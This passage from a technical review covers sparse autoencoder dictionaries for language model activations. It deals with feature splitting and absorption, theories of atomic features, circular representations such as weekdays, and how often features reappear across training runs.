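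Inserting all the novel features lowered the narrow dictionary's error by almost 10%. The full difference in error between the two dictionaries is about 18%, so new information accounts for roughly half the improvement.

Inserting the reconstruction features would count their content twice, so the researchers swap them in instead. They link features in the two dictionaries whose cosine similarity exceeds the threshold, and swap each linked group as a whole. After all the insertions and swaps, the narrow dictionary has become the wide one. Together, the swaps also lowered the error, although individual swaps generally raised it, according to the paper's appendix. They more consistently reduced the number of active features. Much of the added width therefore gives a sparser description of content that the narrow dictionary already covered.

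In some groups, one general feature split into two specific ones. In others, a single feature from the wide dictionary was close to several from the narrow one, as a "blue square" feature would be to "blue" and "square". This second pattern is hard to describe as finer resolution, because the narrow dictionary could already express a blue square by activating two features.

### Taking decoder directions apart

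If the features of a wide dictionary are combinations, it should be possible to recover their parts. Leask and colleagues try this with a meta-autoencoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. They use it to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from a smaller dictionary of 2,304 directions, using four on average.

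The parts often made sense. The direction of an Albert Einstein feature divided into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. An Android feature divided into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test this more widely, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong options were random features, so the test shows that the parts identify a feature's general subject but is weaker evidence that they describe it fully. The descriptions of the parts also drew on text from features containing them, which could include the feature being identified.

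Many of the parts resembled features in a GPT-2 dictionary of 3,072 features, trained in the ordinary way on the network's activations. Replacing each part with its closest match from an ordinary dictionary of similar width and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. So the direction of a feature in a wide dictionary is, to a considerable extent, a sum of directions that a narrow dictionary has found.

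However, the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the unexplained variance may be due to the small number of parts, and some may be specific to the feature. A famous German scientist connected with electricity need not be Einstein, and the network may well have a direction that separates Einstein from others who fit that description. Decomposition alone cannot show whether a feature only combines general parts or also adds something of its own.

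The researchers use both methods to argue against the idea of canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Stitching shows that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-autoencoder shows that many wide features can be broken down. Splitting therefore appears to be a real effect of dictionary width, since wider dictionaries describe the network in more detail, but no width they tested gives a final list of features. They recommend choosing a width to suit the task. When they used single features to classify text in eight datasets, accuracy did not improve steadily with width. When they ablated features to remove one concept without disturbing others, wider dictionaries tended to do worse.

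The evidence covers two language models and might change under different training conditions. Across the GPT-2 dictionaries, width grew by a factor of 128 while the average number of active features rose only from 35 to 44. Limiting a dictionary to a few features per token creates an incentive to combine concepts, however many features it contains.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a final list of features may exist after all. They make the linear representation hypothesis exact by assuming that every representation x is a sum of directions from a fixed set of M, each multiplied by a strength, with at most K strengths above zero on any input. They also assume that the directions are independent enough that two different sparse combinations never give the same x. The atoms are these directions together with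 their strengths.

If the inputs are varied enough to cover every combination of K atoms, this description is close to unique. No dictionary can reproduce every x exactly while using fewer than K features per input. A dictionary with fewer than M features can reproduce every x exactly only if it uses at least 2K features on some input. With K = 10, even a dictionary with M − 1 features needs at least 20 of them on some input. This result does not apply to the merged colours, because colour never occurs without a hue and so the inputs are not varied enough.

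On this theory, real dictionaries have far fewer features than the network has atoms, and only approximate its activations. The researchers prove that such a dictionary still recovers the most common atoms if it has the right sparsity and a loss close to the best possible. A wider dictionary recovers those atoms and adds rarer ones, which is the order Templeton and colleagues observed for elements and cities. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the nth atom falls as 1/n², the number of atoms certain to be recovered grows only as the square root of the width. In simulations, training recovered many more atoms than the proof guarantees.

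Splitting is then a stage that a dictionary passes through. The researchers' example is a family of three atoms in which "pet" is active whenever "dog" or "cat" is. The table assumes that the atoms are orthogonal, that all strengths are 1 and that dogs and cats are equally common.

| Features for the family | Directions, before rescaling | Does a feature fire on every pet? | Cosine between features |
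|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pet + ½ dog + ½ cat | Yes | None to compare |
| 2 | pet + dog; pet + cat | No | 0.5 |
| 3 | pet; dog; cat | Yes | 0 |

Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions in the first two rows molecules. The middle row is the merged dictionary of the colour example, where a broad feature from the narrowest dictionary has disappeared. That feature returns in the last row. The theory therefore predicts that a family becomes crowded as the dictionary widens and then spreads out again.

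The last row requires more than width. When all strengths equal 1, the two mixed features reconstruct the family exactly and more sparsely than separate atoms would, as in the colour example. Separate atoms become worthwhile when the strengths vary and the dictionary may keep two features active for the family. The proof for families like this one therefore assumes that the specific concept can be stronger than the general one. It guarantees only that features fire on the right inputs, because several sets of directions would reconstruct the family equally well.

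### Which features persist

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one based on Llama. Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 features, on 90 million texts. They counted a feature as persisting if every wider dictionary had a match for it with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 72.6% persisted for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Llama-based one. When they matched features by the correlation of their activations instead, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones.

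Splitting can produce a cosine of 0.7, which cannot arise by chance in thousands of dimensions. The mixed direction pet + dog has a cosine of 0.71 with pet, as merged red has with colour, so a pet feature would count as persisting even if the wider dictionary had only the two mixed features. Activation matching has a similar problem. If features are rare and fire at constant strength, a specific feature that covers half of a general feature's firings has a correlation of 0.71 with it. The 70% figure is therefore good evidence that wider dictionaries approximately preserve directions, but weaker evidence that general features survive intact.

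A more direct test used three known hierarchies, based on the first letters of a text, geographical areas and biological species. At each width, the researchers found the feature that best identified each category, then scored it on new examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at one of the two largest widths.

The feature for texts that start with "a" disappears and then returns, as predicted. For each opening, the table gives the share of texts with that opening on which the best feature for it fired.

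| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the missing cases. These gaps, which the previous section called absorption, closed again here. The features chosen for openings with "a" also became less crowded, as the median cosine between their decoder directions fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072.

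But the researchers had also changed the sparsity. TopK kept 32 features per text in the dictionaries up to width 4,096, 64 in those up to width 32,768, and 128 in the two widest. When they allowed 128 at every width, the letter feature no longer disappeared at the middle widths. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from keeping too few features active. If so, a wide dictionary may be crowded because of its sparsity setting, and widening it further would not help. Lim and colleagues found that cosines fell when TopK kept more features, which is consistent with this explanation.

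Peng and colleagues suggest that the features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature are molecules sharing an atom for the region, and that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too high. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, with about 40 active features at every width, may have the same problem. The explanation is plausible, but without an independent way to tell when sparsity is right, a defender of the theory could blame any crowded dictionary on its settings. The theory is also untested on the activations inside language models, where most of the crowding in question occurs. The best sparsity for a single token may be quite different from the best sparsity for a whole text.

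### When the true features are known

In synthetic data, the true atoms are known. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated inputs from 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, with an average of four to eight active per input. In some settings, some directions formed nested pairs, in which one was active only if the other was. He trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty and counted a true direction as recovered if it had its own matching feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

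None of 200 training runs, spread over ten settings, recovered the whole dictionary, and only 0.42% of the true directions across all runs had a match. The median cosine between a true direction and its closest feature ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across settings. Random directions would reach about 0.35, so the learned features were closer to the true directions than chance but still far from matching them. There was also no merging, since no feature came close to a combination of two true directions, even when every direction belonged to a nested pair.

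Reconstruction was nevertheless almost perfect, with an error of at most about 0.1% of the data's average squared length. The autoencoders achieved this by using 75 to 125 features per input, at least ten times the true share in nearly every setting. Training for twice as long made no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it. Another 3,300 runs with the usual small-batch training, over a wider range of settings, also produced no full recovery and no merges, though a third of them had only 128 features, too few for full recovery.

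In one setting, doubling the width from 256 to 512 features raised the share of recovered directions from 0.1% to 3.6%. It also produced the only splits in the original runs, meaning cases where two features matched the same true direction.

Plascencia tested autoencoders in an unfavourable setting, using the plain L1 design without the later changes that improve sparsity, and packing more active directions into few dimensions than many synthetic tests do. The autoencoders' codes were hardly sparse, so the result does not contradict the theorems of Peng and colleagues, which concern dictionaries that are sparse and close to optimal. But the result shows that training can fail to find such a dictionary, even when the data consist only of sparse combinations of fixed directions.

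It also limits what stitching can establish. If adding a feature from a wider dictionary lowers reconstruction error, that feature carries information the narrow dictionary lacked. But Plascencia's autoencoders had almost no error left, and nearly all of their features still pointed well away from any true direction. So a more specific feature that lowers the error may carry real information without marking a distinction that the network makes.

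## The view that crowded features share a multidimensional concept

A feature can carry real information without marking a natural boundary if its concept varies continuously, as temperature, hue and calendar year do. If a network represents such a concept as a position along a curve or on a surface, an autoencoder that can use only a few features at a time has to cover it with many neighbouring directions, each representing one stretch. A feature for "about 20 degrees" and one for "about 22 degrees" would then represent different parts of the same concept. A researcher would have to study the whole group to understand either feature.

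### Covering a circle

The simplest case is a circular concept, such as the time on a 24-hour clock. Suppose the activation is a unit vector that can point anywhere in a plane, m decoder directions are spaced evenly around that plane, and only the feature whose direction is closest to the activation fires. Adjacent directions are separated by an angle of 2π/m, so their cosine similarity is cos(2π/m).

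The autoencoder does worst when the activation lies halfway between two directions, at an angle of π/m from each. Its best reconstruction then uses one of them with strength cos(π/m). This leaves an error of length sin(π/m), so a fraction sin²(π/m) of the squared length is unexplained.

The table gives these values for three widths. The density column is based on an assumed cosine of 0.06 between features inside and outside the circle.

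| Features, m | Adjacent cosine | Unexplained, worst case | Unexplained, average | Density, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.87 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.31 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.66 |
| 48 | 0.99 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.91 |

For a concept that lies on a curve, each doubling of the number of features cuts the error to about a quarter and makes the neighbourhood much denser, but the concept stays the same. A surface needs more features because doubling their number only halves the error.

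The example depends on letting only one feature fire at a time. If two could fire, an autoencoder could reconstruct every point exactly from four directions: the two axes and their opposites, which are needed because activations cannot be negative. A TopK autoencoder would still benefit from covering the circle more finely, because representing a point with one feature instead of two lets another feature fire. Adding features also reduces the L1 penalty, but by smaller and smaller amounts. If the two nearest features reconstruct a point halfway between them, their activations sum to 1/cos(π/m), which is 1.41 for four features, 1.04 for twelve and 1.01 for 24.

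*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports this behaviour in L1 autoencoders trained on points from a circle. ("Manifold" is the usual name for such a curve or surface.) Each feature covered an arc, and the loss kept falling slightly as the researchers added dozens of features.

### How many features one concept can take up

If covering a common concept more finely always lowers the loss, a wide dictionary might use most of its features that way and never represent the rarer concepts. The same paper models this as an allocation problem, in which N features are divided among concepts to minimise the total loss. The frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a concept with n features falls as n^−β.

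When β is larger than α, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to N. When β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide covers only five times as many concepts. A single continuous concept can cause this slower growth. In a simulation where only the most common concept was continuous and β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million features covered 3 million concepts.

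The paper does not settle which case applies to real autoencoders. On spheres of six to eight dimensions, the researchers measured β at about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 features, but only when every activation had the same length. When lengths varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two features per dimension, enough for one feature in each direction along every axis.

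Thresholds probably explain the difference. Suppose a feature fires when the activation's component along its encoder direction exceeds 0.9. It fires within 26 degrees of that direction for an activation of length 1, within 63 degrees at length 2, and never at length 0.5. No fixed threshold gives the feature the same arc at every length. TopK instead compares features with one another, so it could still divide a circle into arcs when lengths vary.

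The researchers estimated α from how firing frequency declines from the most common Gemma Scope features to rarer ones. They measured exponents of −0.57 and −0.74 and took these to suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the paper defines the exponent as −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative, which is the harmless case. Firing frequencies may also be a poor guide to how common the underlying concepts are.

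The decoder directions give more direct evidence. Adjacent features on a circle have a cosine above 0.97 only if there are at least 26 of them. As an earlier section noted, few Gemma Scope features at layer 12 have a neighbour that close. In the one dictionary where the researchers examined these features, every such neighbour was dead, so no two working features were that close. Circles covered this finely therefore seem rare at that layer, though this threshold would miss circles of six or twelve features.

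### Circles for days, months and years

Engels and colleagues searched for multidimensional concepts in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To exclude bundles of simpler concepts, they looked for irreducible representations. A representation is reducible if rotating and shifting it splits it into either statistically independent parts, as "location" might split into latitude and longitude, or a mixture of parts that never occur together, as with dog breeds that each have their own direction. Real data seldom meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers score how close each candidate comes to meeting them.

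The search uses the dictionary's crowding directly:

1. Group the decoder directions by cosine similarity. In the simplest version, two features belong to the same group if a chain of sufficiently close pairs connects them.
2. Reconstruct the activations using only the features in one group.
3. Find the directions in which these reconstructions vary most, and score the resulting planes for irreducibility.

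In GPT-2, this method found groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle in the right order. The three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

The circle usually appeared in the second and third directions of greatest variation. The first direction corresponded to intensity, so the whole shape was closer to a cone. Seven directions spread evenly around a flat circle have a cosine of 0.62 between adjacent days and −0.90 between days three apart. If half of each direction's squared length instead lies along a shared "weekday" direction, the cosines rise to 0.81 for adjacent days, 0.39 for days two apart and 0.05 for days three apart. The shared direction makes all seven days more similar, but adjacent days remain the most similar.

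To test whether the models use the circles, the researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49, and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers then moved the activation at the day's name to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation.

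The plane found through the autoencoder worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to Mistral's activations. At layer 8, it shifted the scores of the two competing answers by 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. It also carried over better to other layers. At layer 6, it had an effect of 2.32, while the plane fitted directly to layer 8 had almost none. The group of features therefore represents something the network computes with. GPT-2 has the same circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so having the circle does not show that a model can use it.

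The researchers found few other interpretable multidimensional concepts, and could not tell whether their method had missed some or whether few exist.

### A ring or seven points?

Engels and colleagues also noticed that the weekdays lay at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. But they found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

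Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved an activation around it in equal steps. At layer 2, the network's later activations and output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the response was smoother. This may explain why others who steered at late layers concluded that the ring was continuous.

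They then looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days. In sentences that gave a clock time and a day, the time shifted the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The researchers also had the model predict an hour. Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

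When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, the activation stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the ring, so it did not fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once the researchers removed this shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

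The step-like response is the weakest part of this evidence. It arises partly because the day names are separate tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a network normally produces. The evidence from the empty gaps does not depend on low sensitivity being a reliable indicator.

If the gaps between weekdays are empty, seven features can reconstruct the weekdays exactly, and adding more would not improve accuracy, although it does in the circle example. The best-known multidimensional concept would then be seven discrete concepts arranged in a circle. The arrangement still matters, since models use it for arithmetic and it can't be seen from any single feature, but it does not show that autoencoders divide a continuous range into arbitrary pieces.

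### Subspaces found through co-occurrence

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped features by how often they fire together rather than by how similar their directions are. For several GPT-2 and Gemma Scope dictionaries, they computed the Jaccard similarity between the sets of tokens on which features fired, then removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 features. This left most features unconnected to any other. For each remaining group, they collected text on which its features fired and plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most.

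One group of features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. It includes features for "some of" and "all of". When both fire, the phrase expresses a quantity in between, which tends to be "many of" if the "some of" feature is stronger and "almost all of" if the "all of" feature is stronger. The ratio of the two activations therefore indicates where the quantity falls on a scale from "some" to "all". In GPT-2, five features in one group similarly fire on different stretches of the random characters at the end of a shortened web address.

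In their weekday group in GPT-2, by contrast, seven features each fire on the name of a different day, and an eighth marks day names that lack a preceding space. The eighth looks like a second Tuesday feature until it is compared with the others. The days again form a ring in calendar order, which is unlikely to be chance because seven items can be arranged around a ring in 360 different orders.

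Features can also co-occur for reasons other than sharing a multidimensional concept. In another GPT-2 group, features for different senses of "how" fired together when the sense was unclear, as in "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest this may reflect uncertainty in the model. The plot shows a continuum between the senses, but that continuum might reflect a choice between separate meanings rather than a concept that varies by degree.

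The groups became smaller and fewer as dictionaries widened, and the researchers conclude that the phenomenon mainly affects small dictionaries. The circle suggests, however, that a group could break up in the co-occurrence graph while its decoder directions became more crowded. When more features share a curve, each covers a shorter stretch, so two features a fixed distance apart fire together less often.

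### Capture, tiling and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a dictionary can represent a curve or surface. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the dimensions the concept occupies and reconstructs every point. In tiling, features specialise in different regions. Tiling may divide the concept cleanly (shattering) or use many features whose regions partly overlap (dilution).

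They prove that an idealised encoder achieves capture if the reconstruction is accurate, k features span the concept's k dimensions, and no two features in the dictionary have a cosine as large as 1/(2k − 1). For a concept in a plane, that limit is 1/3. The average maximum cosines that Khan and colleagues measured in Gemma were 0.39 or more, so the proof neither guarantees nor rules out capture in dictionaries that crowded.

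In synthetic data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, TopK autoencoders came closest to capturing the shapes when they kept about four features per input. They shattered the shapes when they kept fewer features and diluted them when they kept more.

The researchers then trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of several concepts, such as age, temperature and colour, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Accuracy kept improving well past the number of dimensions the concept occupied, so the dictionaries had diluted the concepts. This account also fits Gerasimov and colleagues' observation that features which do not reappear in a new training run still lie in subspaces that do reappear.

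The researchers plotted the activation of each calendar-year feature against the year. Many features rose and fell smoothly over a limited range of years, and neighbouring ranges overlapped. Others peaked every ten years, following the last digit, so they do not cover a single continuous range. The decade and the last digit look more like two separate properties, as colour and shape are.

The paper's result on crowding is less favourable to this section's view. For colours, weekdays and temperature, the researchers took the three most useful features for each and tested whether measures of similarity could sort the nine into their groups. Decoder cosine and Pearson correlation failed. Containment did well, as did couplings from an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. This model assigns each pattern of active features a probability:

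p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it does not. The terms hᵢ account for how often each feature fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how two features depend on each other after accounting for all the others. Features that capture a concept together have positive couplings, while features that tile it without overlap have negative ones. Using these couplings without labels, the researchers recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

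The test used only nine features, and the way they were chosen may have biased the result against cosine similarity. A search for the three most useful features on a circle would tend to pick ones far apart, and three evenly spaced directions have pairwise cosines of −0.5. Engels and colleagues avoid this problem by linking features through chains of neighbours. Even so, a high neighbour density can at most identify the features closest to a given feature, and the rest of its group may point in other directions.

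### Telling a curve from an ordinary split

The cosines between decoder directions in a group give two clues that its features lie along a curve. Each feature is most similar to its neighbours on the curve, and similarity falls with distance. If the curve occupies few dimensions, the decoder directions also fit within those dimensions, however many features cover it. The table compares three invented groups of twelve features. Its last two columns give the share of the directions' total squared length that lies in the best-fitting two dimensions, before and after subtracting the directions' mean.

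| Group | Cosines within the group | Best two dimensions | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced on a circle | 0.87 for neighbours, falling to −1 | 100% | 100% |
| Twelve merged colours | 0.5 for every pair | 58% | 18% |
| Copies of one direction | 1 for every pair | 100% | Nothing remains |

Each new merged colour adds a dimension because its hue is orthogonal to the others, so a large group of them does not fit in a plane. Sharding produces copies of one direction, which need only one dimension, so the number of dimensions also distinguishes sharding from a curve.

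The way activation passes between features can also indicate whether they share a concept. As the concept changes gradually, one feature on a curve should weaken while its neighbour strengthens, as the features for "some of" and "all of" do. Testing this requires an independent measure of the concept, such as the year or temperature given in the text. The sparsity rule can hide the gradual change. If twelve features are evenly spaced around a circle and only one can be active at a time, a feature still fires at 0.97 of its maximum just before its neighbour replaces it. The encoder's values before the sparsity cutoff would show the gradual change.

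None of these clues is strong evidence on its own. Three features can be arranged on a ring in only one order, and four in only three, so finding the right order in a small group means little. Negative couplings are also weak evidence, because features for mutually exclusive categories produce them too.

### Clusters from discrete hierarchies

A hierarchy of discrete concepts can also produce a crowded group. *Broken Latents*, a study of toy models, describes how absorption mixes the general concept's direction into the decoder directions of the specific features. Specific features that share a general concept therefore move closer together, even if the network represents their concepts at right angles.

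A hierarchy with several levels can also produce graded similarity like that of a curve. Suppose the network adds separate directions for "colour", "warm" or "cool", and the particular hue. If the autoencoder merges all three into one feature for each hue, red and orange have a cosine of 2/3, while red and blue have 1/3. Related features are closer, as they are around the Golden Gate Bridge feature, although nothing varies continuously. Unlike on a curve, all warm colours are equally close to one another, and similarity drops in a single step between warm and cool. With few features and noisy cosines, a hierarchy and a curve would be hard to tell apart.

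A circular arrangement is not conclusive evidence either. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that correlations in the training data can produce one, and other work in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but did not use the circle in its computation. Their own test is stricter. It requires that ordinary inputs fall between the known points and that moving to those positions changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Weekdays failed this test, but they are discrete. The case for continuous concepts rests on examples such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested in this way.

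## Whether crowded features reappear when training is repeated

If a dictionary cuts a continuous concept into arbitrary stretches, a second training run should make the cuts in different places. Retraining from another random initialization therefore tests all three views. A feature has seed stability if the new dictionary contains a match for it.

On the defect view, individual colour shards should rarely reappear if the way colour is divided depends on accidents of training. The merged red feature should reappear even though the network stores colour and red separately, because it lowers the training loss in every run. On the resolution view, crowded features mark distinctions that the network makes, so most should reappear, except those for rare concepts that only some runs have room for. Features that tile a curve should change from run to run, while the subspace they occupy stays the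 same.

Comparing decoder directions is not enough to test the prediction about curves. If four features are evenly spaced around a flat circle, every point on the circle is within 45 degrees of one of them, so any feature on the circle from a second run has a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.707. Most studies count 0.7 or higher as a match. Features placed arbitrarily around the circle would therefore count as stable, and only their activations could show that they had moved between runs.

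### How much two runs have in common

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the initialization. They then paired the features of the two autoencoders, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, using the Hungarian algorithm, which matches features one to one so that their average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cos similarities were at least 0.7.

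By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B dictionaries with about 131,000 features, the figure was only 30%. Leask and colleagues had found matches for 94% of features in GPT-2, but Paulo and Belrose point out that those dictionaries were smaller and used an L1 penalty. In Paulo and Belrose's own GPT-2 runs, autoencoders with an L1 penalty also overlapped more than TopK ones.

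Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its description predicted when it fired with a score of 0.91 out of 1. Its assigned partner in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.27 to it and responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

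Wider dictionaries and a larger k reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose argue from this that absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence. Absorption becomes more common with a smaller k and with longer training, but both changes made the runs agree more.

Autoencoders can also reconstruct about equally well yet share few features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. At 25 million, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference, but for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B only 16.9% of features met the criterion above, compared with 2.2% at 5 million and 28.9% at 50 million. These figures may overstate how often features reappear, because in two of the three example pairs in the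 paper, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same initialization.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two runs will converge on the same dictionary if they minimise the same loss with enough data, training finds the best dictionary, and only one dictionary is best (ignoring the order of its features). Runs that differ only in their seed have the same loss and data, so if they learn different dictionaries, either training did not find the best one or several are equally good. Paulo and Belrose favour the first explanation and attribute it to the loss's many local optima. The multidimensional view implies the second, since a curve can be tiled equally well from any starting point.

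### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

A comparison of two runs gives each feature only a yes or a no. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token, so that they could estimate a probability:

p̂(i) = (number of other runs with a decoder direction at cosine 0.7 or more to dᵢ) / 95

A feature counts as stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average p̂ was about 0.75, but most features either reappeared nearly every time or almost never did. The criterion for a match is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets several features match the same one. Allowing shared matches makes little difference, since one-to-one matching of decoder directions gave almost the same matches.

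The rule that enforces sparsity had a large effect, as this selection from their results shows.

| Rule | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
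| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

L1 autoencoders were by far the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU matched the reconstruction of the least sparse TopK setting with a third as many unstable features, so the trade-off between stability and reconstruction is not fixed.

As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, far fewer features were stable. Stability therefore depends on something the network has learned, and does not result automatically from fitting similar dictionaries to similar data.

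Unstable features also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, so the unstable group fired about 1.6 times as often in total. Removing the unstable group still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token prediction than removing the stable group. Where the automatic descriptions were reasonably accurate, 39% of the descriptions of unstable features mentioned a "substring", compared with 11% for stable ones.

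### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features of different runs at least occupy the same part of the space. They measured how many dimensions a set of decoder directions spreads over by its effective rank. This takes the singular values of the matrix of directions, divides each by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and computes:

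effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Effective rank is 1 if all the directions are parallel and d if they spread evenly over all d dimensions. In GPT-2, where d is 768, sets of unstable features had an effective rank of 0.59d to 0.65d, depending on the cutoff for "unstable". Stable sets of the same size had an effective rank of 0.80d to 0.81d. The main dimensions of one run's unstable set also accounted for other runs' unstable sets nearly as well as those sets' own main dimensions did. The researchers conclude that training often settles on different directions within a shared region.

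A synthetic test supports this. It used 32-dimensional data built from 100 known directions, 80 of them unrestricted and 20 confined to a single plane, with eight active on each input. Features for the unrestricted directions reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the directions in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

Simple rotation within the plane would have given a higher figure. If each run had spread 20 features around the plane, almost every one would have had a neighbour within 45 degrees in the next run and so counted as a match. The learned features must have left much of the plane uncovered or had components outside it. The experiment shows that low-dimensional structure can make features unstable, but the mechanism is more complicated than an arbitrary choice of axes. The researchers do not claim that low-dimensional structure explains every unstable feature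 in a real model.

### Crowded features reappear more often

Lim and colleagues measure crowding, which the work above does not, because they want to predict stability from a single training run. For each setting, they trained three TopK autoencoders with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, using up to a billion tokens. They call a feature stable if it has a decoder match in both other runs, at a cosine threshold of 0.7, and unstable if it has a match in neither. They exclude features with one match, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

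The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and 3.4% with 256. Most features in the last dictionary were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. An autoencoder that uses 256 features to describe a 512-dimensional activation is hardly sparse, so this setting is weak evidence about ordinary dictionaries.

The researchers computed six statistics for each feature and trained a simple classifier on them. They report its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stable feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for 64 active features.

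| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss when removed from the six |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour density, k = 10 | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Rise in reconstruction error without the feature | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation when firing | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder row | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 | 0.004 |
| All six together | 0.869 | – |

Neighbour density was the best single predictor of stability, and crowded features were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to learn an isolated direction but could learn different features in a crowded region.

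The last column shows that removing density from the classifier lowers its performance slightly less than removing mean activation does, so the other statistics can also predict much of what density predicts. Crowded features may be stable partly because they are strong features that matter to the reconstruction. Firing frequency does not explain the link between density and stability, since density predicted stability about equally well among rare and common features.

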